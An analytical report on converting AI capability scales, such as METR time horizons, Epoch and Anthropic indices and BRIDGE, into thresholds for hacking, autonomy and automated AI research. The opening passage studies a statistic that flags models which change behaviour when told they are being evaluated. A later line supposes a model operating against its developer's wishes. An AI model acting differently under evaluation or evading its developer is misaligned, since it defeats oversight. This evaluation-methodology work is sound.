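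The study also tests a way to find individual models that a scale describes badly. A person-fit statistic measures how surprising a model's pattern of successes and failures is, given its estimated ability. The researchers told models, on either all or some of the questions, that they were being evaluated and should be extremely cautious. When set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models, the statistic flagged at least 80% of the runs in which the model changed its behaviour selectively, but only 35% of those in which it changed throughout.

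For a hacking threshold, the statistic would probably work best in a joint fit of hacking and general tests. A model trained on less hacking material might look like an ordinary weaker hacker on a scale built only from hacking tests. Comparing its hacking results with its mathematics and programming results would show that the weakness is specific to hacking, and an unusually strong hacker would stand out in the same way. CAISI could then give such models a full set of hacking tests instead of relying on the link.

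## Autonomy thresholds stated in hours of human work

A limit of 1,241 points means little to anyone who hasn't studied the scale. METR uses a more familiar unit, human working time. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to complete it, and a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. A developer could then set a limit such as "a week of human work" for models that act on their own.

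METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for individual models but no number of hours at which a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic doesn't state its threshold for automated research in hours either. The following calculations therefore use an invented limit of 40 hours, about one working week.

### Human time as difficulty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise, gave the same tasks to AI models, and fitted a success curve to each model's results. In a research note from March, METR (2026) writes the curve as

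p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β is the slope, and h is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed half the time. This is the usual success curve, with ln t as the difficulty and ln h as the ability. The horizon is measured in human working time rather than the model's running time, and models are typically several times faster than people at tasks they complete.

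The conversion formula now gives a threshold in hours. If a model must succeed at a rate of p* on tasks of length T, its 50% horizon has to be

h* = T × (p*/(1 − p*))^(1/β)

tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5: a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of the two is 5.5, which corresponds to a slope of 0.81. A model with this slope needs a 50% horizon of 219 hours to complete 80% of 40-hour tasks, but only about 7 hours to complete 20% of them.

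METR's standard method fits a separate slope for each model, whereas most of the scales above fit slopes for tasks or benchmarks. Two models with the same 50% horizon can therefore have different success rates on 40-hour tasks, so the 80% requirement doesn't correspond to a single 50% horizon. Using one slope for all models would remove this problem, and METR found that this approach predicted results on unfamiliar tasks best.

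A 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model can therefore be fully reliable at some tasks much longer than its horizon. If one of those is the dangerous task, the model will be able to do it before reaching a limit based on the average.

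### Whether the tasks are long enough

METR's time horizon estimates rose quickly in early 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. But the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR's data could not rule out that the model had already passed a 40-hour threshold.

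The interval is so wide because METR had too few long tasks. Its suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. When METR left out the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because the model had done very well on a handful of research engineering tasks. In May, when METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

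METR updated the measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that would take a person about a working week. The best models are therefore close to or past a limit of 40 hours at 50% success.

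Adding longer tasks doesn't make it possible to measure time horizons at very high success rates. METR (2026) estimated that measuring a 99% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time, would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. If even 2% of the tasks were broken and impossible to complete, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

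### Forty hours on the Epoch scale

Many models have an Epoch ability value but no measured horizon. To connect the two, Ho and colleagues took the models that had both, fitted a straight line to a random 60% of them, and checked it on the other 40%. The result, from late 2025, is

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

where C is ability on their original scale. The fit explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon.

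Forty hours is 2,400 minutes, and the natural logarithm of 2,400 is 7.78. The threshold point is therefore

C = (7.78 + 4.58)/3.69 = 3.35

GPT-5 had an ability of 2.65, so the threshold was 0.70 units above it, at about 166 on the public index.

The formula does well for models whose horizons METR had measured by then. It predicts 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 (measured at about 4), 108 minutes for both o3 and Grok 4 (measured at 92 and 110), and 181 minutes for GPT-5 (measured at 137). But forty hours is over 17 times GPT-5's measured horizon, so the threshold depends on the line staying straight far beyond the data.

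A later fit, in Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (2026), looks much tighter. It explained 97.7% of the variation among 14 reasoning models and predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos. But fits to so few models often look better than they are. Ho and colleagues got 97% from FrontierMath alone, with about ten models, and suspected the figure was that high because the sample was so small.

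On Ho and colleagues' line, the horizon doubles with an increase of only 0.19 units of ability, or about 4 index points. Errors of that size are common for a threshold on the index, and one could turn a 40-hour limit into an 80-hour limit.

The required success rate moves the threshold further. The table converts several requirements for 40-hour tasks, using ratios between 50% and 80% horizons that METR obtained for two models:

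| Required success on 40-hour tasks | Ratio used | 50% horizon needed | C | Public index, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5 (GPT-5) | 7 hours | 2.89 | 156 |
| 50% | none | 40 hours | 3.35 | 166 |
| 80% | 4 (Opus 4.6, adjusted) | 160 hours | 3.73 | 175 |
| 80% | 5.5 (GPT-5) | 219 hours | 3.81 | 177 |
| 80% | 10 (Opus 4.6) | 400 hours | 3.97 | 180 |

The two ratios for Opus 4.6 differ because the model occasionally failed tasks that take people only minutes. These failures make the fitted S-shaped curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% one. When METR refitted the curve as if the model had solved every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and the 80% horizon rose from just over 1 hour to just over 2. It seems wrong for a few failures on short tasks to move a limit for week-long tasks by 5 index points, so a developer who requires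 80% success would do better to measure success on long tasks directly.

### BRIDGE: hours for tasks nobody has timed

METR's method is expensive because skilled people have to do the tasks. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) instead infer the hours from AI results. They combined METR's tasks with four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and GDPval (assignments from 44 occupations). They then fitted the two-parameter success curve to the available results, which covered about half of the possible pairs of model and task.

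They then used 170 METR tasks with known human times to draw a line:

ln(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time, and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by 2.26. Liu and colleagues assign hours to an untimed task by estimating its difficulty based on which models solve it, then reading the time off the line. A task three units harder than a one-hour task should take a person 2.26³, or about 11.5 hours. The best model in their data had a horizon of about 2 hours, so a 40-hour threshold is 3.7 units above it.

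A developer could use this method to express a hacking threshold and a programming threshold in the same unit without timing anyone. But METR's tasks range from about a second to 30 hours, so even with an R² of 0.81, the errors for single tasks can be large. If the natural logarithms of the human times had a standard deviation of 2.5, for example, the typical error would be a factor of 3, and a task that the line places at 40 hours could easily take a person 13 hours or 120.

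Liu and colleagues checked the predictions on two benchmarks with independent human times. On SWE-bench Verified, which sorts tasks into four broad time categories, the predictions rose with the categories and matched them better than two language models' guesses did. On Cybench, 92.3% of predictions were between half and twice the time that the first human team took, but the predictions explained only 45% of the variation in those times. The Cybench check left out challenges that no model had solved, so BRIDGE gives no trustworthy time estimates for the hardest tasks, where a developer would most want them.

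The method's estimates also differ from METR's for at least one important model. Liu and colleagues' best model, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about 2 hours, while METR measured about 5. They had results for Opus 4.5 only on SWE-bench Verified, which may explain the gap. Opus 4.5 would have exceeded a developer's 3-hour limit by METR's measurement but not by Liu and colleagues' estimate.

BRIDGE also helps to explain why METR's ratios between 50% and 80% horizons are so large. The typical METR task has a steep slope of 3.92 on the BRIDGE scale, so raising success from 50% to 80% on one such task takes only as much extra ability as making it a third longer would cancel out. On a GDPval task, with a slope of 1.10, the equivalent increase in length is a factor of 2.8. For GPT-5, METR's ratio is 5.5 because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for a model, and mixing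 them flattens the curve. (Part of the steepness is artificial, since Liu and colleagues counted a METR task as solved if the model succeeded in at least half of its attempts.)

### A bend between 2 and 30 minutes

Both METR's curve and BRIDGE assume that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on 228 METR tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that never falls as tasks get longer. The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, meaning that a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for these systems than a 2-minute one.

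The bent curve predicted results on unfamiliar groups of tasks better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and for most individual models the difference was too small to be sure of. BRIDGE's good fit doesn't contradict the bend, because a line through tasks from one second to 30 hours can fit well overall and still be wrong over a short part of that range.

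A bend changes how much ability a threshold in minutes or hours requires. Suppose that each doubling of human time adds 0.5 logits of difficulty on the straight parts, but only 0.05 logits between 2 and 32 minutes. A model then needs 0.2 logits more ability to raise its horizon from 2 minutes to 32, but 2 logits more to raise it from 32 minutes to about 8.5 hours, although both are 16-fold increases. Limits of 5 and 20 minutes would be practically the same, and a small measurement error could put a model on either side of both.

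The bend also affects the 50% horizon that corresponds to a required success rate. In this example, completing 80% of 16-minute tasks requires a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours. A developer who assumed a straight line with 0.5 logits per doubling would calculate 1.8 hours and set the limit too low.

GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes falls inside the flat region, where success barely changes with task length, so the estimate is imprecise. The ratio of 5.5 may therefore be a poor guide to tasks of several hours. BRIDGE has a similar problem, since tasks of 2 and 30 minutes are about equally difficult for models and its line would predict about the same completion time for both.

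Limits between about 30 minutes and a day are better supported. Difficulty rises clearly with human time in this range, and Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for the strongest models hardly differ from those of the straight line. A 40-hour limit has less support because their data ends at 30 hours. They see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks, and they sketch a future curve with new flat and steep stretches. If the curve were flat from 30 to 100 hours, for example, a model that had just reached a 30-hour horizon would also be close to passing a 100-hour limit.

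They also found that METR's published horizons look more like plain ability values than horizons. When they converted their own ability estimates to minutes with a simple rescaling that left out the bend, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). Ho and colleagues' straight line between Epoch ability and log horizon may fit so well because it connects two measures of ability. The match also suggests that a developer could state the limit as an ability value and give the hours only as a rough translation, which the developer would have to revise whenever someone learned more about the curve.

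### Who was timed

METR's human times come from professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years of experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They had no prior knowledge of the project they worked on, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A model with a 40-hour horizon can therefore do work that would take a newcomer a week but might take an employee who knows the code only a day or two.

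METR estimates each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times and ignores failed attempts. Suppose one person finishes in 2 hours, another finishes in 8, and a third gives up after 8. METR's estimate would be 4 hours. If the third person would have needed at least 8 hours to finish, including that time would raise the mean to at least 5 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%, or about 2 index points on Ho and colleagues' line.

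Dropping failed human attempts also makes the comparison with people uneven, because a model's failures count against it. A model with a 4-hour horizon completes half of the 4-hour tasks, but the people METR timed didn't complete all of them either. To judge whether a model is as reliable as a professional, a developer would need the professionals' success rate.

For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successful human attempts to measure the time, so it used an expert's estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that this is more common for long tasks. METR calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true time, and 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of 3. The tasks that appear longest are more likely to have overestimated times, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR's rough correction lowers these models' 50% horizons by about 30%,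 though METR can't rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%. Omitting failed attempts biases the horizons in the opposite direction, but nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

These errors matter less if a developer ties the limit to particular tasks. If every human time were 40% too short, correcting the times would lengthen the tasks and the models' horizons by the same factor, so a model that solved half of the chosen tasks would still solve half of them. The errors matter more if the limit refers to an actual week of work. ErnestScribbler estimates that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about 5 index points.

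### Beyond software

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can usually check the answers. METR found that horizons in other fields also grew exponentially but differed in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies in which human time predicted AI success poorly, one on understanding videos and one on a broad range of workplace tasks. Where that happens, hours are a bad unit for a threshold, even if a difficulty scale estimated from AI results still works.

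Human projects that take months usually also require collaboration, which the tasks leave out. A model trying to operate on its own against its developer's wishes would face people who were looking for it and might shut it down. Solving a well-defined programming task is only weak evidence that the model could cope with such opposition.

The programming results are more relevant to a threshold for automated AI research, but research also depends on judgment, which some tasks in the November update required. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful, although METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

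OpenAI reported a similar gap between METR's original tasks and real assignments from its employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons estimated from models' Epoch scores were 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those on real work inside Google. On Ho and colleagues' line, these ratios correspond to 22 and 23 index points, more than the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. The exact ratios are uncertain because the companies' tasks and ways of measuring human time may differ from METR's. Still, a 40-hour limit on tidy programming tasks could be more than 20 points away from a 40-hour limit on real research, so a threshold of "40 hours" is ambiguous unless the developer specifies the kind of task.

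## Anthropic's internal index and its AI research threshold

Anthropic once measured progress towards automated research partly in hours of human work. Since April 2026, it has also used its own version of Epoch's index. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes two ways to reach the AI research threshold, the first based on how able models are and the second on how fast their ability is growing. Either models can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, roughly fitting two years of progress into one.

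### Scores counted as hours

METR times people on tasks of many lengths. Anthropic instead keeps the task fixed and equates certain scores with hours of human effort. In one task, the model speeds up a kernel, a small program that runs on an AI chip. A 4-fold speedup counts as 1 hour of human work, a 200-fold speedup as 8 hours, and a 300-fold speedup as 40 hours. The table adds results for Mythos 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which the public can use with extra safeguards as Fable 5:

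| Task | Highest human-hour mark | Claude Opus 4.5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a kernel | 300× = 40 hours | 252× | 399× | 431× |
| Forecasting a time series (error) | below 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.71 | 4.55 | 4.51 |
| Speeding up language-model training | above 4× = 4–8 hours | 16× | 61× | 70× |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | above 12 = 4 hours | 19.5 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
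| Writing a compiler (tests passed) | 90% = 40 hours | 69% | 77% | 85% |

(The language-model figures come from a re-run in June, after Anthropic found that earlier results had depended on which processor each run happened to get.)

The hours are a very uneven scale. On the kernel task, going from 1 hour to 8 takes a 50-fold increase in the speedup, but going from 8 hours to 40 takes only a 1.5-fold increase. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190× with Anthropic's standard software for running the model, which is just below the 8-hour mark. The same model reached 427× with experimental software, which is well above the 40-hour mark.

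The conversion formula doesn't work for a speedup, which has no maximum and therefore no odds. Evaluators could instead count each run that reaches 300× as a success and report the share of successful runs, but Anthropic reports the best speedup, which tends to rise with the number of runs.

Anthropic used these tasks only to rule out that a model had reached the threshold. A model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to accelerate research, but a model that passed might still be unable to do so. Once Mythos Preview had passed every mark in the table except the compiler's, Anthropic could no longer use the tasks for this purpose. It published the June scores only for comparison and did not run the tasks on Mythos 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) appeared in September.

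### A private version of Epoch's index

Anthropic calls its index the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. It applies Epoch's method to about 300 models, most from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most internal. A model that runs both with and without extended reasoning counts as two separate entries.

Anthropic puts the public and internal results in one table and fits them together. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the two sets, so an error in those results could shift most of the internal benchmarks relative to the public ones. Comparisons between Claude models tested on the same internal benchmarks would hardly change, but a comparison between a Claude model and GPT-5 could be several points off. Anthropic warns that AECI values are not directly comparable with the public index.

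Anthropic's chart of the index uses the conversion formula to show a handful of benchmarks as bars next to the models. Each bar runs from the ability implied by a 25% score to the ability implied by a 75% score, and its midpoint, the 50% point, is the benchmark's difficulty. Readers can also use the bars to find other thresholds. A bar's length is 2 ln 3 divided by the slope, and the logit of 90% is also 2 ln 3, so the 90% point is one bar length above the midpoint. For example, if a bar ran from 150 to 162, the 90% point would be at 168.

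The compiler's 40-hour mark is a score of 90%, so it can also be converted to an AECI value. In June, Mythos Preview had an AECI of 158.9 and passed 77.2% of the compiler tests, while Mythos 5 had an AECI of 161.3 and passed 85.3%. The success curve through these two points has a slope of 0.23 and reaches 90% at an AECI of about 163. This is a rough estimate. If the true slope were half as steep, the mark would be at about 165.

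### What the error bars leave out

Most of the benchmarks are too easy to place Mythos Preview precisely. To estimate the uncertainty, Anthropic refits the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For Mythos 5.1, the estimate is 162.0 and the range is 158.2 to 169.0. The range extends nearly twice as far above the estimate as below it, as you would expect when most of the benchmarks are too easy.

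The true uncertainty is probably larger, because any two of the random subsets share most of their benchmarks and so give similar results. For a plain average, the spread between such subsets is half the usual standard error. An ability estimate is not a plain average, but if the same factor applied, the range for Mythos 5.1 would be roughly 154 to 176.

The refits also can't show how the results would change with benchmarks that Anthropic doesn't have. If the whole collection favours the skills of Claude models, nearly every random subset will too. Anthropic says that benchmark selection is its greatest uncertainty and that a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

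Anthropic also refits the whole index when it adds new data, which changes earlier scores. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 in June but 159.5 in September, so the same model would have exceeded a limit of 161 in June but not in September.

The refit would have moved the compiler mark too. If it shifted the mark as much as it shifted Mythos 5, the mark fell from about 163 in June to 161.4 in September. Mythos 5.1, at 162.0, is below the June mark but slightly above the September one. Anthropic didn't give Mythos 5.1 the compiler task, so a converted threshold would be useful here, but anyone still using the June mark would have got the wrong answer.

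### A required score for replacing researchers

Anthropic also has a test, called CoBench, for its first condition, the replacement of its research staff. The model receives a snapshot of the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85%. With a slope of 1, a score of 85% corresponds to an ability 1.73 logits above the benchmark's difficulty.

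The index is a poor guide to which model is closer to this mark. Mythos 5.1 is 1.3 points above Claude Opus 5 on the AECI but scored slightly lower on CoBench. Anthropic suspects that the lower score is partly an artefact of Mythos 5.1's tendency to run shorter investigations. Like the human-hour tasks, CoBench can only show that a model has not reached the threshold.

### Comparing slopes

For the second condition, Anthropic plots the AECI against time. It includes only models that set a new high, fits one straight line before a chosen break and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 means that ability is rising twice as fast as before. A summary page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, gives the slopes for the three breaks that Anthropic tried with Mythos Preview:

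| Break at | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio depends on a single model, Mythos Preview, the only one after Opus 4.6. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's results about two months after releasing Opus 4.6. If it had waited another two months, the same score would have given roughly half the slope.

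The ratio of two slopes doesn't depend on the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 100 to every ability leaves both slopes unchanged. Dividing every ability by 23 changes the slopes from 15.5 and 28.8 to 0.67 and 1.25, but their ratio is still 1.86. Anthropic can therefore compare rates of progress without precisely linking its index to Epoch's.

The slope ratio does change if the scale is transformed nonlinearly. Suppose ability rises by a steady 16 points a year, so the slope ratio is 1. On Ho and colleagues' line, the time horizon doubles about every 4 index points, so it grows 16-fold each year. Measured in hours, the gain in the second year is 16 times the gain in the first, so the same models' progress accelerates sharply in hours even though it is steady in index points.

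Even a slight bend in the scale matters when the limit is a ratio of 2. If a different success curve compressed the scale by a fifth above the break, a ratio of 2.0 would become 1.6. This remains possible because straight-line success curves fit Epoch's scores about as well as S-shaped ones. A limit on ability itself is less affected, because bending the scale keeps its values in the same order.

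### Why Anthropic didn't count the bend

Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because employees who used it every day did not find it close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. The company also gave four reasons why the faster rise in the index did not show that AI had doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic says the gains it could identify came from human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the models available at the time had not helped significantly. This is the most direct of the four reasons, but outsiders can't check it because the details are secret. METR later provided some support for it, after its staff spent eleven weeks examining the company's research for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving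 Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

Anthropic also points out that the index is a lagging measure. Mythos Preview's score reflects the work that went into it, which older models may have sped up, while its own effect on research would only appear in the scores of later models. This is true and is a reason to wait for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the model is below the threshold. A developer that relied on the index alone would not learn that a model had crossed the threshold until it had scored at least one later model.

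A third argument concerns productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as without AI. Progress also requires computing power for experiments, so Anthropic estimates that the overall speedup is below 2 and that doubling the pace would take about ten times as much uplift, or roughly a fortyfold productivity gain. If progress grows as a fixed power of productivity, these figures imply an exponent of about 0.19, since 40^0.19 is roughly 2. A fourfold productivity gain then speeds up progress by a factor of only 1.3.

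With an exponent of 0.5, the same gain would double the pace, so the argument depends almost entirely on the exponent, which is hard to measure. However, METR suspects that the staff overestimated their productivity. If the true gain was twofold, progress would be 1.14 times as fast with Anthropic's exponent and 1.41 times as fast with an exponent of 0.5.

Anthropic investigated several early claims that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution on its own. The contributions were real but smaller than they first seemed, and in some cases the model had reliably carried out a human's plan. This is good evidence that AI did not make a few spectacular discoveries, but weaker evidence against a general speedup, which could come from thousands of small contributions that nobody would report as breakthroughs.

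### A jump or a faster trend

Later models offered a better test. If AI were increasingly speeding up its own development, each new model should rise further above the old trend. In June, Mythos 5 was about as far above that trend as Mythos Preview had been. After Mythos 5.1 showed the same pattern in September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had been a "one-time event" that raised the trend line without making it steeper.

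The published values fit this explanation. Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points higher than Mythos Preview after nine weeks, a rate of about 14 points a year. Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points higher than Mythos 5 after twelve weeks, or about 11 points a year. Both rates are close to the old slope of about 15, but the intervals are so short that a 2-point error in either gain would change its annual rate by 9 to 12 points.

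A single jump can also look like acceleration for a while. If ability normally rises by 15 points a year, a one-time jump of 6 points makes the average rate 1.4 times normal over one year but only 1.13 times normal over three. A rule that requires a sustained doubling guards against this, but it responds later.

METR's November assessment estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The period includes the Mythos Preview jump, and METR also had data on unreleased models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Either factor could explain part of the difference from Anthropic's reading.

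The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

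### What has to double

By then, Anthropic's own estimates were also close to 2. In August, Anthropic wrote in its public Risk Report that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company called it plausible that it had exceeded that factor, and that METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

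Before its share sale, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Anthropic nevertheless decided that Mythos 5.2, released on November 9, did not meet the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects to that decision and cites METR's estimate of 1.9.

The disagreement is partly about what has to double. In its system cards, Anthropic checks for a doubling caused by AI itself. As Cotra describes the July version of the company's policy, overall progress has to be twice as fast as its best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI has to be a plausible cause. The threshold is also met if Anthropic expects such a pace, even if it hasn't yet appeared in the index.

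METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If overall progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would give a speedup of 1.72. For AI alone to give a speedup of 2, overall progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before. METR's interval includes both 2 and 2.25, so its data are not enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold on either reading.

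### A floor that ignores the cause

Outsiders can't check the attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold for automated research that doesn't depend on this attribution. An evaluator measures AI progress, establishes its past trend, and determines whether a new model breaks that trend. Anterola and colleagues consider this threshold workable now and argue that it covers the wording of all three major companies' thresholds.

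Anthropic compares slopes in the same way, but then looks for the cause of the acceleration. It objects that more staff or computing power could also trigger a threshold based only on the overall pace. This objection is reasonable if crossing the threshold would stop development, but weaker if crossing it would only lead to an outside investigation, since the investigators could then look for the cause, and anyone could use a public index to check whether the threshold had been crossed.

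The Mythos Preview results show how much the evaluator's choices could affect such a floor. The same scores gave a ratio of 1.86 or 4.28 depending on which break was chosen, and two later models made the acceleration look more like a single jump. Companies that adopt a common floor would need to agree in advance on the index, the baseline period, and how long the faster trend must last.
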